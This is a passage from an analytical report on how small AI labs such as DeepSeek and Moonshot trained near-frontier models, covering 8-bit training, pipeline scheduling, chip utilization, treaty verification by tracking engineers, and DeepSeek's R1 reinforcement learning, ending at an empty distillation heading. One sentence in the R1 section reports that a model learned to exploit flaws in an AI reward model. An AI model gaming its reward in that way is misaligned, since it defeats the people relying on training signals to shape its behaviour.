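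Training speed also depends on which servers a job runs on. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning servers at random can make training two to three times slower because of network congestion, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook.

### The methods behind V3

The first method was 8-bit arithmetic, at a time when most developers trained with 16-bit numbers. An H800 can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and they take up half the memory. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values. Software normally uses one scale to fit a whole table of numbers into the range those values cover, so one unusually large number can cause the small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek gave every group of 128 intermediate results its own scale, so a large number affected only its own group.

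The chip caused a second problem. When an H800 adds up a long list of 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2%. So after every 128 products, its code moves the total to another part of the chip that adds with 32 bits. This work required people who would think to measure the error and who could program the chip almost instruction by instruction to fix it. DeepSeek also left the most sensitive steps, including attention, at higher precision. When it tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

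The second method, DualPipe, is a schedule for the 16 stages. They work like an assembly line, which wastes time while it fills and empties. Suppose a stage takes time F to process a small portion of a batch and time B to work out the adjustments. In an ordinary pipeline with P stages, each chip is then idle in every training step for

(P − 1) × (F + B)

With 16 stages, that is 15 full turns. DualPipe feeds portions in from both ends, which cuts the multiplier from 15 to 7, and reorders the work to shorten each wait. It also pairs portions so that a chip calculates for one while the other's data is in transit. Nearly all of the exchange between experts overlapped with calculation in this way. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of remaining idle time in each 20-second step.

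Designing such a schedule requires knowing in detail how long each operation takes, but DeepSeek took the idea of splitting the adjustment step in two from earlier published work. Outsiders have since improved on the result. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that feeding the pipeline from both ends, which requires two copies of the parameters, turned out to be unnecessary.

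DualPipe works only if moving data takes up little of the chip's capacity. An H800 has 132 processing units, which handle both calculation and communication. DeepSeek wrote its own communication code, which needs only 20 of them. It wrote parts of this code in PTX, an Nvidia language one step above the chip's machine code, so that communication would not slow the calculations on the other 112.

DeepSeek also designed V3 to suit the network. Links within a server were about three times as fast as those between servers, so V3 sends each token to experts in at most four servers. One copy of the token crosses the slow network to each server, and the fast links pass it on. To keep popular experts from holding up the rest, V3 adds a small bonus or penalty to each expert's score when choosing where to send a token, and DeepSeek's software adjusts these amounts after every training step. This design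 required understanding the chip, the network and the model together.

V3's compressed attention memory took more mathematical skill than programming skill. To generate each token, a language model uses stored numbers for every earlier token. V3 compresses these to 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes each, over 61 layers, that is 70,272 bytes per token, compared with 516,096 for Llama 3.1-405B. The saving matters mainly when the model generates text, for users or during reinforcement learning, so it did little to reduce the cost of pretraining. The idea came out of a young researcher's side interest, so not all of DeepSeek's efficiency came from veteran engineers.

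### The cluster and its file system

These engineers had practised on High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* how they built it from ordinary servers with a cheaper version of the chip, using 122 network switches instead of the 1,320 that Nvidia's standard design would have needed. The cluster gave about 80% of that design's performance for half the price.

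The cheaper hardware created problems that the engineers had to solve in software. Nvidia's standard library for combining adjustments moved only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second between servers. After consulting AMD and Nvidia engineers, the team traced this to a limitation of the servers' AMD processors. The team wrote a replacement that adds the adjustments on those processors and reaches 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second.

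The team also wrote its own file system, 3FS, which can read 8 terabytes per second from 180 storage servers. It can save the state of a training run in seconds. It usually does so every five minutes, so a hardware failure destroys at most five minutes of work. Failures are routine on a cluster this size. The chips' own checks missed some memory errors, which ruined training runs, so the team began testing every server weekly. People learn about such faults mainly by running a large cluster for years.

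An and colleagues credit the software to "several dozen in-house developers". Many of them seem to have later worked on V3, which DeepSeek trained on a newer H800 cluster connected to the same file system. Of the 15 people who wrote the 2025 paper on V3's hardware, nine, including Liang, also co-wrote the Fire-Flyer paper, which lists 52 authors. The Fire-Flyer paper covers work up to 2024, so some of the nine may have joined after High-Flyer built the older cluster, but the overlap supports the view that DeepSeek had an experienced engineering core.

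### How much of the chips' speed DeepSeek used

Training V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb means each H800 chip did 343 trillion operations per second. The H800 does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second according to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data. V3's training therefore ran at about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak.

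This estimate is slightly too low because the rule of thumb leaves out comparisons between each token and earlier ones. DeepSeek counts 250 billion operations per token, while the rule gives 222 billion. Using 250 billion raises the result to 386 trillion operations per second, or 39%, close to the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured. They also report 43.7%, but that figure includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not use.

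A bigger omission is that V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives a way to combine the two peaks:

effective peak = 1 / (8-bit share / 8-bit peak + 16-bit share / 16-bit peak)

If 85% of V3's operations used 8 bits, the effective peak was about 1,720 trillion operations per second and utilization was 22%. The 39% figure is better for comparing V3 with 16-bit runs, while 22% better shows how much speed DeepSeek left unused.

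Comparable figures for other developers are scarce. The Llama figure below comes from *The yield rate of large training clusters*, a blog post by the AI company Ceramic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first open-weight model from Reflection, an American start-up. The figure in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* comes from an internal memo.

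| Training | Utilization | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | One run, measured against the 16-bit peak |
| Llama 3.1-405B | About 40% | One run on 16,000 chips, with every parameter active |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 56% | Small research models |
| Beam | 18% on average, 21% when running steadily | Pretraining of a mixture-of-experts model |
| xAI | About 11% | A fleet of about 500,000 chips in early 2026 |

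V3's utilization was good but not extraordinary. A researcher at one of xAI's rivals told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to pass 40%. The researcher called 11% appallingly low, although a figure for a whole fleet can include chips that sit idle between experiments. Beam, the closest to V3 in design, had a utilization of 21%. That would be about as good as V3's if Reflection measured against the 8-bit peak, and about half as good if it used the 16-bit peak.

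DeepSeek reached 39% utilization even though its mixture-of-experts design is hard to run efficiently. Such a design needs less arithmetic, but the time chips spend waiting can cancel out that benefit. In experiments on 64 chips, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that one mixture-of-experts design needed fewer operations than another for much of the training, but lost that lead when utilization was included. V3 kept its advantage over Llama because the two models had almost the same utilization.

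### The case for tracking systems engineers

If few people can write such code, verifiers might learn more by watching them than by watching AI researchers in general. There is good evidence that they are scarce. Vlad Feinberg, who leads an area of pretraining at Google DeepMind, described "voracious demand" at all the frontier labs for people who write kernels, the small programs that run directly on AI chips. He said this in June 2026 in The Peterman Post's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*, an interview about how to get a job at such a lab. xAI's low utilization also suggests that a lab can have money and chips but still lack the skill.

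One project can involve very few people. Feinberg recalls that about five people, working in shifts across Paris and Mountain View, California, kept the training of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash running for 40 days. But they relied on software and data centres that many others at Google had built. At DeepSeek, the cluster software alone took several dozen people.

These engineers would make good witnesses to a secret government project. To fit a model to a computer network, they have to know roughly how big the model is and how many chips will train it, so the government could hardly hide the nature of the project from them. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a blog post based partly on conversations with leaders of frontier labs, warns against separating engineers too much from the people who train the models. A project that separated them for secrecy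 would probably work less well.

Many of them also leave a public record of their work. Feinberg advises applicants to improve open-source software for running language models, and such projects usually record who contributed what. But a list of contributors would include many people who have never worked on a large training run and would miss those who worked only on private code.

High-Flyer's history is a more serious difficulty, because its engineers learned to run 10,000 chips at a hedge fund, where nobody tracking AI lab staff would have looked. Chipmakers, cloud companies and supercomputing centres employ people with similar skills. Verifiers would have to watch all these employers, and their list of people would soon be much longer than a few hundred names.

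### Published libraries and AI-written code

The other view is that the skill matters less once someone has released the code. DeepSeek published its communication code as DeepEP and its 8-bit multiplication code as DeepGEMM. Nvidia's free Megatron Core library now includes DeepEP, supports 8-bit training and has a worked example of tuning V3. On Nvidia's GB300 chips, it runs V3 at 1,233 trillion operations per second per chip, about three times what DeepSeek got from the H800. Much of that gain comes from the faster chip, but a new lab can get the same speed without writing any PTX.

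Newer hardware also removes some of the problems that DeepSeek's engineers had to work around. Some of what made V3's engineers exceptional in 2024 was their knowledge of one chip's weaknesses. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, can apply separate scales to small groups of numbers in hardware. Nvidia also sells systems that connect 72 chips with fast links, compared with eight in DeepSeek's servers, so much less data has to cross the slow network.

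Someone still has to configure a library. Nvidia warns in its report that removing one bottleneck in mixture-of-experts training often moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and it gives a step-by-step procedure for handling this. Following such a procedure is easier than inventing one. Interconnects estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Newcomers can also learn the basics from public material. Feinberg set a demanding series of exercises for would-be recruits, and someone sent in answers within about a week. Solving exercises takes far less skill than writing V3's communication code, but the quick response suggests there are more capable beginners than the labs have hired.

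AI systems could reduce the need for experts further. Chip code suits them unusually well, because a computer can test a new version for correctness and speed. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had made one matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, in days instead of the weeks experts would have needed. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, because the kernel was a small part of the training work.

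Coordinating thousands of chips is harder to automate than speeding up one kernel, because a full test occupies a large and expensive cluster. Feinberg's account of the job market is also evidence that AI had not replaced kernel engineers by June 2026, a year after AlphaEvolve. But demand for engineers can be strong even when much of their work is automated. If AI tools let one engineer do the work of five, a lab with billions of dollars of chips might want more engineers, while a small secret project might need only one or two.

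### Whether a lab with ample chips needs the skill

A lab could also make up for less efficient code by using more chips. If DeepSeek had not overlapped the exchange of data between chips with calculation, V3's pretraining would have taken about twice as long. Using 16-bit arithmetic could at most have doubled the time again. Together, these changes would have raised the cost from $5.3 million to up to about $21 million, or required roughly 8,000 chips to finish on schedule. DeepSeek had only about 2,000 H800s, but 8,000 would have been just 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had at the time.

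In practice the lab would need somewhat more than 8,000 chips, because adding chips brings diminishing returns. When An and colleagues doubled the number of chips training a small mixture-of-experts model from 320 to 640, each training step ran only 1.64 times as fast. Larger clusters also have more frequent breakdowns. A lab can therefore do without the people who wrote V3's communication code, but it still needs people who can keep a large cluster running.

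xAI shows how far a lab can get with poor utilization. At 11%, its 500,000 chips did as much useful work as about 140,000 would at 40%, which was still far more than DeepSeek could do. The waste had consequences, though. xAI has since handed its first large cluster to Anthropic for running models, and Tom's Hardware reports that its mixture of chip types had made it too inefficient to train xAI's own model, Grok.

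Labs with plenty of chips still compete for systems engineers because small improvements are worth so much. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, so a 1% saving would be worth $160 million. The labs' demand for the skill is therefore weak evidence that training a large model requires it.

Low-level systems engineering matters most to a project that is short of chips or has to use unusual ones. An and colleagues noted in 2024 that the software for alternatives such as Huawei's chips was less mature than Nvidia's, so a project using them would have to write more of its own software. A treaty that restricted chips would put a secret project in much the same position as DeepSeek, with too few chips to waste. Tracking systems engineers would be most useful under such a treaty, and much less useful if a government could secretly gather tens of thousands of modern Nvidia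 chips.

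## Other lean labs, successful and failed

Besides DeepSeek, three Chinese companies with fewer than 1,000 staff (Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax) have released models less than ten months behind the frontier, and Xiaomi's model team is probably in the same range. About half of the small teams known to have trained models on a similar scale have come that close, so DeepSeek was not a lucky exception. But these labs learned a lot from one another, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes would be, and no small lab outside China has kept up with the best of them.

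### The labs compared

The table shows each lab's highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index and its lag at release, calculated as before from the frontier models just above and just below it. For DeepSeek, the table uses the April version of V4 Pro, the last big release before the lab's expansion. Where Epoch has no score, it lists a recent or well-known model. Scores for labs other than DeepSeek and Moonshot date from June 2026, and a dash marks missing data.

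| Lab | Founded | Staff around release | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | About 300 | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 8.5–10.4 |
| Moonshot | 2023 | About 300 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1–2 × 10²⁵, assumed tokens | 4.4–5.3 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 883 in its prospectus | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | – (4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7) | 6.9–8.3 |
| MiniMax | 2021 | 385 in its prospectus | M2.5, February 2026 | – (4.3 × 10²⁴ for M1) | 8.1–9.9 |
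| Xiaomi's MiMo team | First model in 2025 | – | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, April 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | – |
| StepFun | 2023 | – | Step 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | – | – |
| Mistral (France) | 2023 | – | Medium 3, May 2025 | – (2.1 × 10²⁵ for Large 2) | 7.8–10.5 |
| Arcee (US) | 2023 | About 30 | Trinity Large, January 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁴, rule of thumb | – |
| Allen Institute for AI (US) | 2014 | – | OLMo 2 13B, December 2024 | 4.6 × 10²³ | – |

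A model without a score can still be strong. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) listed Xiaomi's newer MiMo-V2.6-Pro first among the models that K3.1 Pro had overtaken on Artificial Analysis's index. Xiaomi had evidently built one of the strongest open-weight models. That index also gives shorter lags than Epoch's, as it did for K3. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

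Mistral has fallen further behind the frontier. Its Large 2, released in July 2024, was 3.5 to 4.8 months behind, and Medium 3, released ten months later, was about twice as far behind. A chip shortage probably doesn't explain the start of this decline, since Large 2 took six times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. It was also easier to be close to the frontier in mid-2024, because the best score on Epoch's index had risen by less than two points in the 13 months after GPT-4, which gave followers time to catch up.

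Arcee shows that a small team can pretrain a large model from scratch. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters and took about 40% as much compute to train as V3. Epoch has not scored it, so it is hard to say how far behind the frontier it was. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit, is a poor test of whether small teams can reach the frontier, because it builds models mainly so that researchers can study every part of them, including the training data. Its OLMo 2 13B took about a seventh of V3's compute.

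### Moonshot, from 40 people to Kimi K3

Moonshot had about 40 people in 2023, the year Yang Zhilin and his partners founded it. According to ChinaTalk's *Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI* (2024), a translated interview, Yang earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and spent time at Google Brain and Meta AI. He was first author of two widely cited papers, one of which extended the length of text a transformer could handle. He also worked on Pangu and Wudao, two of China's earliest large models.

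Moonshot is therefore a weaker example than DeepSeek of a lab whose staff learned the craft outside the leading labs. A verifier who tracked former employees of American labs would have found Yang. But his two papers date from 2019, before GPT-3, so he probably didn't learn at Google or Meta how to manage anything like a modern frontier run. He brought research experience and some practice with large models, and his team had to work out much of the rest.

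In the February 2024 interview, Yang called computing power a necessary condition and was "quite confident" that Moonshot could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used only 3% of that amount, and that K2.5, released the following January, used 6%. K3 probably used only 10% to 20%. Although Alibaba and Tencent were among its investors, Moonshot evidently could not get, or chose not to buy, the compute its founder had wanted.

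By late 2024, Moonshot also had a monthly advertising budget of tens of millions of yuan for its chatbot and was still struggling against competitors, according to Liu (2026), a writer whom the company let observe its offices for 100 hours. Then DeepSeek released R1. At Moonshot's next annual meeting, its recruiters asked what to tell candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek. Management narrowed the company's focus to the model itself, and a member of the algorithm team told Liu that "in a way, DeepSeek saved us".

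K2 came out six months after R1. In November 2025, CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. K3 followed in July 2026. It was four to six months behind the frontier by the most believable estimate, though analysts in Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, described the gap as weeks.

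Moonshot had just over 300 employees in March 2026, according to Liu, and 凤凰网 gave about the same figure for September. The team grew roughly seven- to eightfold from 2023, then stayed about the same size through its most successful release. The average age was under 30, and about 80% of the staff had attended one of China's elite universities.

Many of Moonshot's employees seem to have learned the work there. One employee, Dan, joined straight from university, where he had trained only models of about 7 billion parameters on 32 chips. At Moonshot he had to design models, debug the computing cluster and prepare data, often all at once. Experience elsewhere did not always help. Another employee had seen at least three mid-level or senior recruits from big technology companies fail to settle in. But Moonshot did hire some people from Silicon Valley. Liu gives only employees' first names, so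 outsiders can't check how many had worked on large models before joining.

Liu's description of a training run illustrates tacit knowledge well. Staff begin each day by checking dashboards with hundreds of thousands of measurements. Some print out the tokens that caused unusually large adjustments, to find out why. In one run, important parameters stored as 16-bit numbers began to behave dangerously, and the team switched them to 32 bits while training continued. The company neither paid Liu nor edited the article, but it relies on what employees chose to say, and they had reason to make the work sound heroic.

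AI may also have helped Moonshot stay small. The company reported on its Kimi blog that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in the model's development. If so, Moonshot needed less labour from kernel specialists, whom other labs were competing to hire.

### Labs that stopped or fell behind

Inflection and Adept, two American start-ups, had plenty of know-how. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-founded Inflection in 2022, and the company later raised $1.3 billion in a single round. Epoch estimates, with low confidence, that training its first model in 2023 took 10²⁴ FLOP. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the company's roughly 70 employees. Inflection had money, chips and experienced people, but its chatbot, Pi, had not become much of a business.

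David Luan, who later gave the estimate of under 150 experts, co-founded Adept. Amazon hired him and much of his team in June 2024. Adept said that continuing to build its own large models would have taken a lot of fundraising, so its main problem was probably money. Both companies had the know-how and stopped anyway, so neither case is evidence that know-how is scarce.

Comparing a lab's model with a rival's from about the same time can show whether the lab lacked know-how or chips. If the lab used more compute and got a lower score, it was probably less skilled. The figures here are Epoch's.

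| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Score | Comparison model | Compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | November 2023 | 6.1 × 10²³ | 116.8 | Llama 2-70B | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113.2 |
| Baichuan2-13B | September 2023 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 102.1 | Llama 2-13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 105.2 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 111.4 | Llama 2-70B | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113.2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | December 2024 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 123.7 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 |
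| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 130.5 | DeepSeek-V3, March version | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 137.1 |

The Chinese start-up 01.AI did well on this test. Its Yi-34B scored higher than Meta's best model of 2023 and took three-quarters as much compute to train. But by early 2025 the company's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had decided to leave training the largest models to companies that could afford it. 01.AI's last big model, Yi-Lightning, had taken less than half as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The company seems to have lacked money and chips, and perhaps the customers to fund its training.

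Baichuan, another Chinese start-up, trained a 13-billion-parameter model that was about as good as Meta's model of the same size, within the margin of error. But training it took only about 1% of the compute used for GPT-4, so it is little evidence of whether Baichuan could have managed a frontier run. The company has since concentrated on medical AI, which suggests it was looking for customers, though it may also have changed direction because it was falling behind its competitors.

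Falcon-180B is a clearer failure of know-how. The Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government funds, trained it with nearly five times as much compute as Meta used for Llama 2-70B, but it scored no better. However, Falcon's score is very uncertain, and the top of its range is above Llama's. The gap is clearer for Amazon's Nova Pro, whose score range is entirely below DeepSeek-V3's. But Epoch calls its compute figure for Nova Pro speculative, and Amazon may have cared more about making the model cheap to run than about making it as capable as possible.

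Meta's failure was the most surprising. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was only one or two months behind the frontier. Maverick, the best Llama 4 model Meta released in April 2025, was 6.7 to 9.5 months behind and scored the same as DeepSeek-V3, which was three months older. Meta had money, users and far more chips than DeepSeek. Maverick took less compute than V3, so Meta's choice of a fairly small model may partly explain the result. But Scout, the other Llama 4 model Meta released, took more compute than V3 and did worse. Meta also previewed a much larger third model, Behemoth, and then postponed it.

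Llama 4 came out while the recipe for training top models was changing. The best models by then were reasoning models, and Meta had none to release. This fits Luan's view that incumbents lose much of their advantage when the recipe changes. Meta had also lost people, including two researchers who had worked on the first Llama and left to help found Mistral. So it probably lacked know-how, or at least the management to use what it had.

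Meta responded by creating a lab under Alexandr Wang and hiring researchers from its rivals at very high pay. In April 2026, a year after Llama 4, its Muse Spark was about four months behind the frontier. This is some of the best evidence that experts are scarce, because Meta already had almost everything else and nearly caught up after hiring them. It isn't conclusive, since Meta also added chips that year and could have fixed its organization without the new recruits.

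### How many labs tried

Successful labs are easy to find, so a list of them can make success look more common than it is. Suppose we know of five small labs that came close to the frontier, but not how many tried. If six tried, the success rate was 83%, and a government starting a similar project could expect it to work. If sixty tried, the rate was 8%, and the government would need about twelve such projects for each success.

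The best way to tell the two cases apart is to count attempts, but it is unclear what counts as an attempt. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that only 23 of 324 open-weight models, or 7%, beat every earlier open model. That rate is too low for this purpose, because many of the 324 were small models that nobody expected to set a record, and one lab could account for a dozen of them.

A fairer count includes only developers that put at least 10²⁴ FLOP into one model. This leaves out giants such as Amazon and Alibaba, along with xAI, which had far more money and chips than a lean lab. Epoch's list then has at least ten developers:

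- DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Mistral, which each released a model within about ten months of the frontier
- Xiaomi, which probably did too
- 01.AI, Inflection, Databricks and the Technology Innovation Institute, which have no scored model that close

That is a success rate of 50–60%. It rises to 63–75% without 01.AI and Inflection, which probably stopped for lack of money or customers. Both ranges are closer to five in six (83%) than to five in sixty (8%).

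These rates are still likely to be too high. At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP, 10²⁴ FLOP is only about $1.6 million of chip time, but few investors would pay for the research behind such a run without some sign that the team was good. Teams that did badly in small experiments never got that far. Others may have finished a large run, been disappointed and published nothing. StepFun and Arcee are missing from the count because Epoch's list does not include their large models. If both labs' models were far from the frontier, the rate for all attempts would fall to between 42% and 50%.

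### Whether the successes are independent

Five labs that each found their own way to the frontier would be strong evidence that others could do it. Five labs that all depended on one good teacher or one published design would be much weaker evidence. Survey researchers have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household tend to give the same answers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

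Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the average correlation between their results. Five labs count as five independent cases if ρ is 0, but as only 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, if ρ is 0.5. Nobody has measured ρ for AI labs, but several connections between them suggest it is well above zero.

The labs share teachers and universities. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua, where Yang studied, and some of DeepSeek's early authors also had links to the university. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who helped found Z.ai, led the Wudao project, which Yang worked on. By Liu's count, Moonshot hired more than 100 people in a year through friends and friends of friends, so know-how probably spreads through these networks as well. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo lab, previously worked at DeepSeek. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta.

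They also share investors. Alibaba and Tencent have backed Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Baichuan. Investors mostly supply money and cloud computing, so sharing them matters less for know-how. But it means one or two companies' enthusiasm could explain why so many Chinese labs had enough money and computing.

The strongest connection between these labs is probably model design. Moonshot's K2 has much the same design as DeepSeek-V3, and the diagram of K3 on Moonshot's Kimi blog still includes a version of the compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced with V2. The timing also supports a connection. On Artificial Analysis's index, the open-weight lag peaked at nearly ten months around V3's release, then shrank to between two and three and a half months as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all drew closer. DeepSeek may have solved some of the hardest problems for all four labs.

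Shared teachers and colleagues matter more for a treaty than a shared design does, because a secret project could use DeepSeek's papers, as Moonshot did, but might still need someone like Luo or Yang.

These labs may also be atypical because of where they are. The small labs that have stayed close to the frontier since 2025 are all Chinese, while Mistral has fallen behind and Arcee has yet to show how close it is. China has many well-trained engineers, and its best graduates often stay to work for labs such as DeepSeek. An American or European start-up has to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for similar people. A government with fewer engineers to draw on than China should therefore expect a lower chance of success than these labs had.

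## Following the frontier and setting it

Fast following means reaching a capability after another lab has shown it is possible, and frontier setting means reaching it first. In general capability, the lean labs have so far only followed. The leaders' work showed them that their goals were achievable and gave them hints about method and some of their training data. The fourth premise, that their success did not depend on the leaders, is therefore false as stated. But the leaders disclosed few details, so DeepSeek and Moonshot had to work out many for themselves.

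### What a follower is spared

A lab at the frontier cannot know in advance whether an idea will work on a large scale, or at all. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and roughly how good the result can be. It often knows the general method too, which spares it some failed approaches, and it may be able to collect training data from the leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and work towards it.

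Followers still have to do research. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the leaders' methods. A follower must also train a new model after it learns of a method. If that takes three months, the leaders gain that much time, even if the follower understood the method on the first day.

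Waiting does make a given capability cheaper, because methods improve. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a lab that gets there t months after the leader needs

follower's compute = leader's compute / g^(t/12)

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts g at about 6, so a follower six months behind would need 41% of the leader's compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, cites an earlier estimate of 3 for pretraining alone. Its own estimate, based on models from 2023 to 2025, is 16 to 60, so the follower would need only 13% to 25% of the leader's compute. A commenter on its forum copy objects that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive this result, because their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, the lower estimates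 are a better guide for a lab following an efficient leader.

### Published papers and former employees

DeepSeek-V3 draws heavily on published research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 listed for V3. That share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work.

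Many of the other methods did not come from today's leading labs. Besides Google's transformer, Barnett's examples include AdamW, a method from the University of Freiburg for adjusting parameters, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention developed mainly at Stanford. A lab can therefore depend heavily on other people's papers without depending much on OpenAI or Anthropic. But Barnett's list leaves out post-training, and it cannot include methods that the closed labs have kept secret.

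Know-how also spreads when researchers gossip or change jobs. This probably mattered little for DeepSeek, which has no known senior recruits from the leading American labs, but it mattered a lot for Mistral and for Meta's recovery after Llama 4. Higher pay also draws researchers to the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leading labs may therefore gain as much know-how from job moves as they lose.

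### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The table compares what OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) discloses with what *DeepSeek-R1* describes.

| | What OpenAI disclosed about o1 | What DeepSeek did for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a 2024 mathematics competition | 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o | 80% |
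| General approach | Large-scale reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning | The same |
| Learning algorithm | Not disclosed | GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in early 2024 |
| Rewards for reasoning tasks | Not disclosed | Fixed rules that checked the answer and its format |
| Examples of reasoning in the training data | Not disclosed | None for R1-Zero, thousands for R1 |

OpenAI also reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. It published a few samples of the model's reasoning, in which o1 corrected its own mistakes and tried new approaches. OpenAI hid the rest of the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek therefore could not have copied o1's reasoning on a large scale just by asking it questions, though it could have collected o1's final answers.

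Outsiders had to guess at the rest. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* tried to reconstruct the system from a few general paragraphs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning written by people. DeepSeek found that it could do without such examples, which it might have spent months collecting if it had followed the common guess.

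GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a simplified form of an older reinforcement learning algorithm. In R1's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer got a reward r, from which the algorithm calculated the answer's advantage:

A = (r − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing, so the questions can't be too easy or too hard for the model. GRPO saves memory and computation because it doesn't need the second model, usually about as large as the first,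 that the older algorithm uses to predict rewards.

With this method alone, R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the mathematics competition. DeepSeek credits two researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewards for correct answers were enough to make the model reason at length. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. When DeepSeek tried to fix this with a few thousand readable examples, the competition score fell to 59% and recovered only after several more stages of training. DeepSeek also found that when another AI model set the rewards, the model in training learned to exploit that model's flaws. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only for general tasks, and only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. OpenAI's announcement contained no guidance on these choices.

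The o1 announcement probably helped DeepSeek mainly by giving it confidence. DeepSeek had already used reinforcement learning on mathematics before September 2024, so it might have reached R1 without o1. But o1 showed that the approach would keep working at a much larger scale, which must have made it easier to commit chips and good researchers to it.

DeepSeek was also an efficient follower. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took a total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Four months of efficiency gains at Epoch's rate of sixfold a year would account for less than a factor of two. If the guess about o1 is right, most of the difference must have other causes, such as the design of V3, the model R1 was built on.

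Other labs also followed o1 within months. Something similar happened in biology with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. The team probably already knew a lot about proteins, just as DeepSeek already had V3 and GRPO. Both cases suggest that an announcement is most useful to groups that are already close to building the same thing.

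### How much distillation helps

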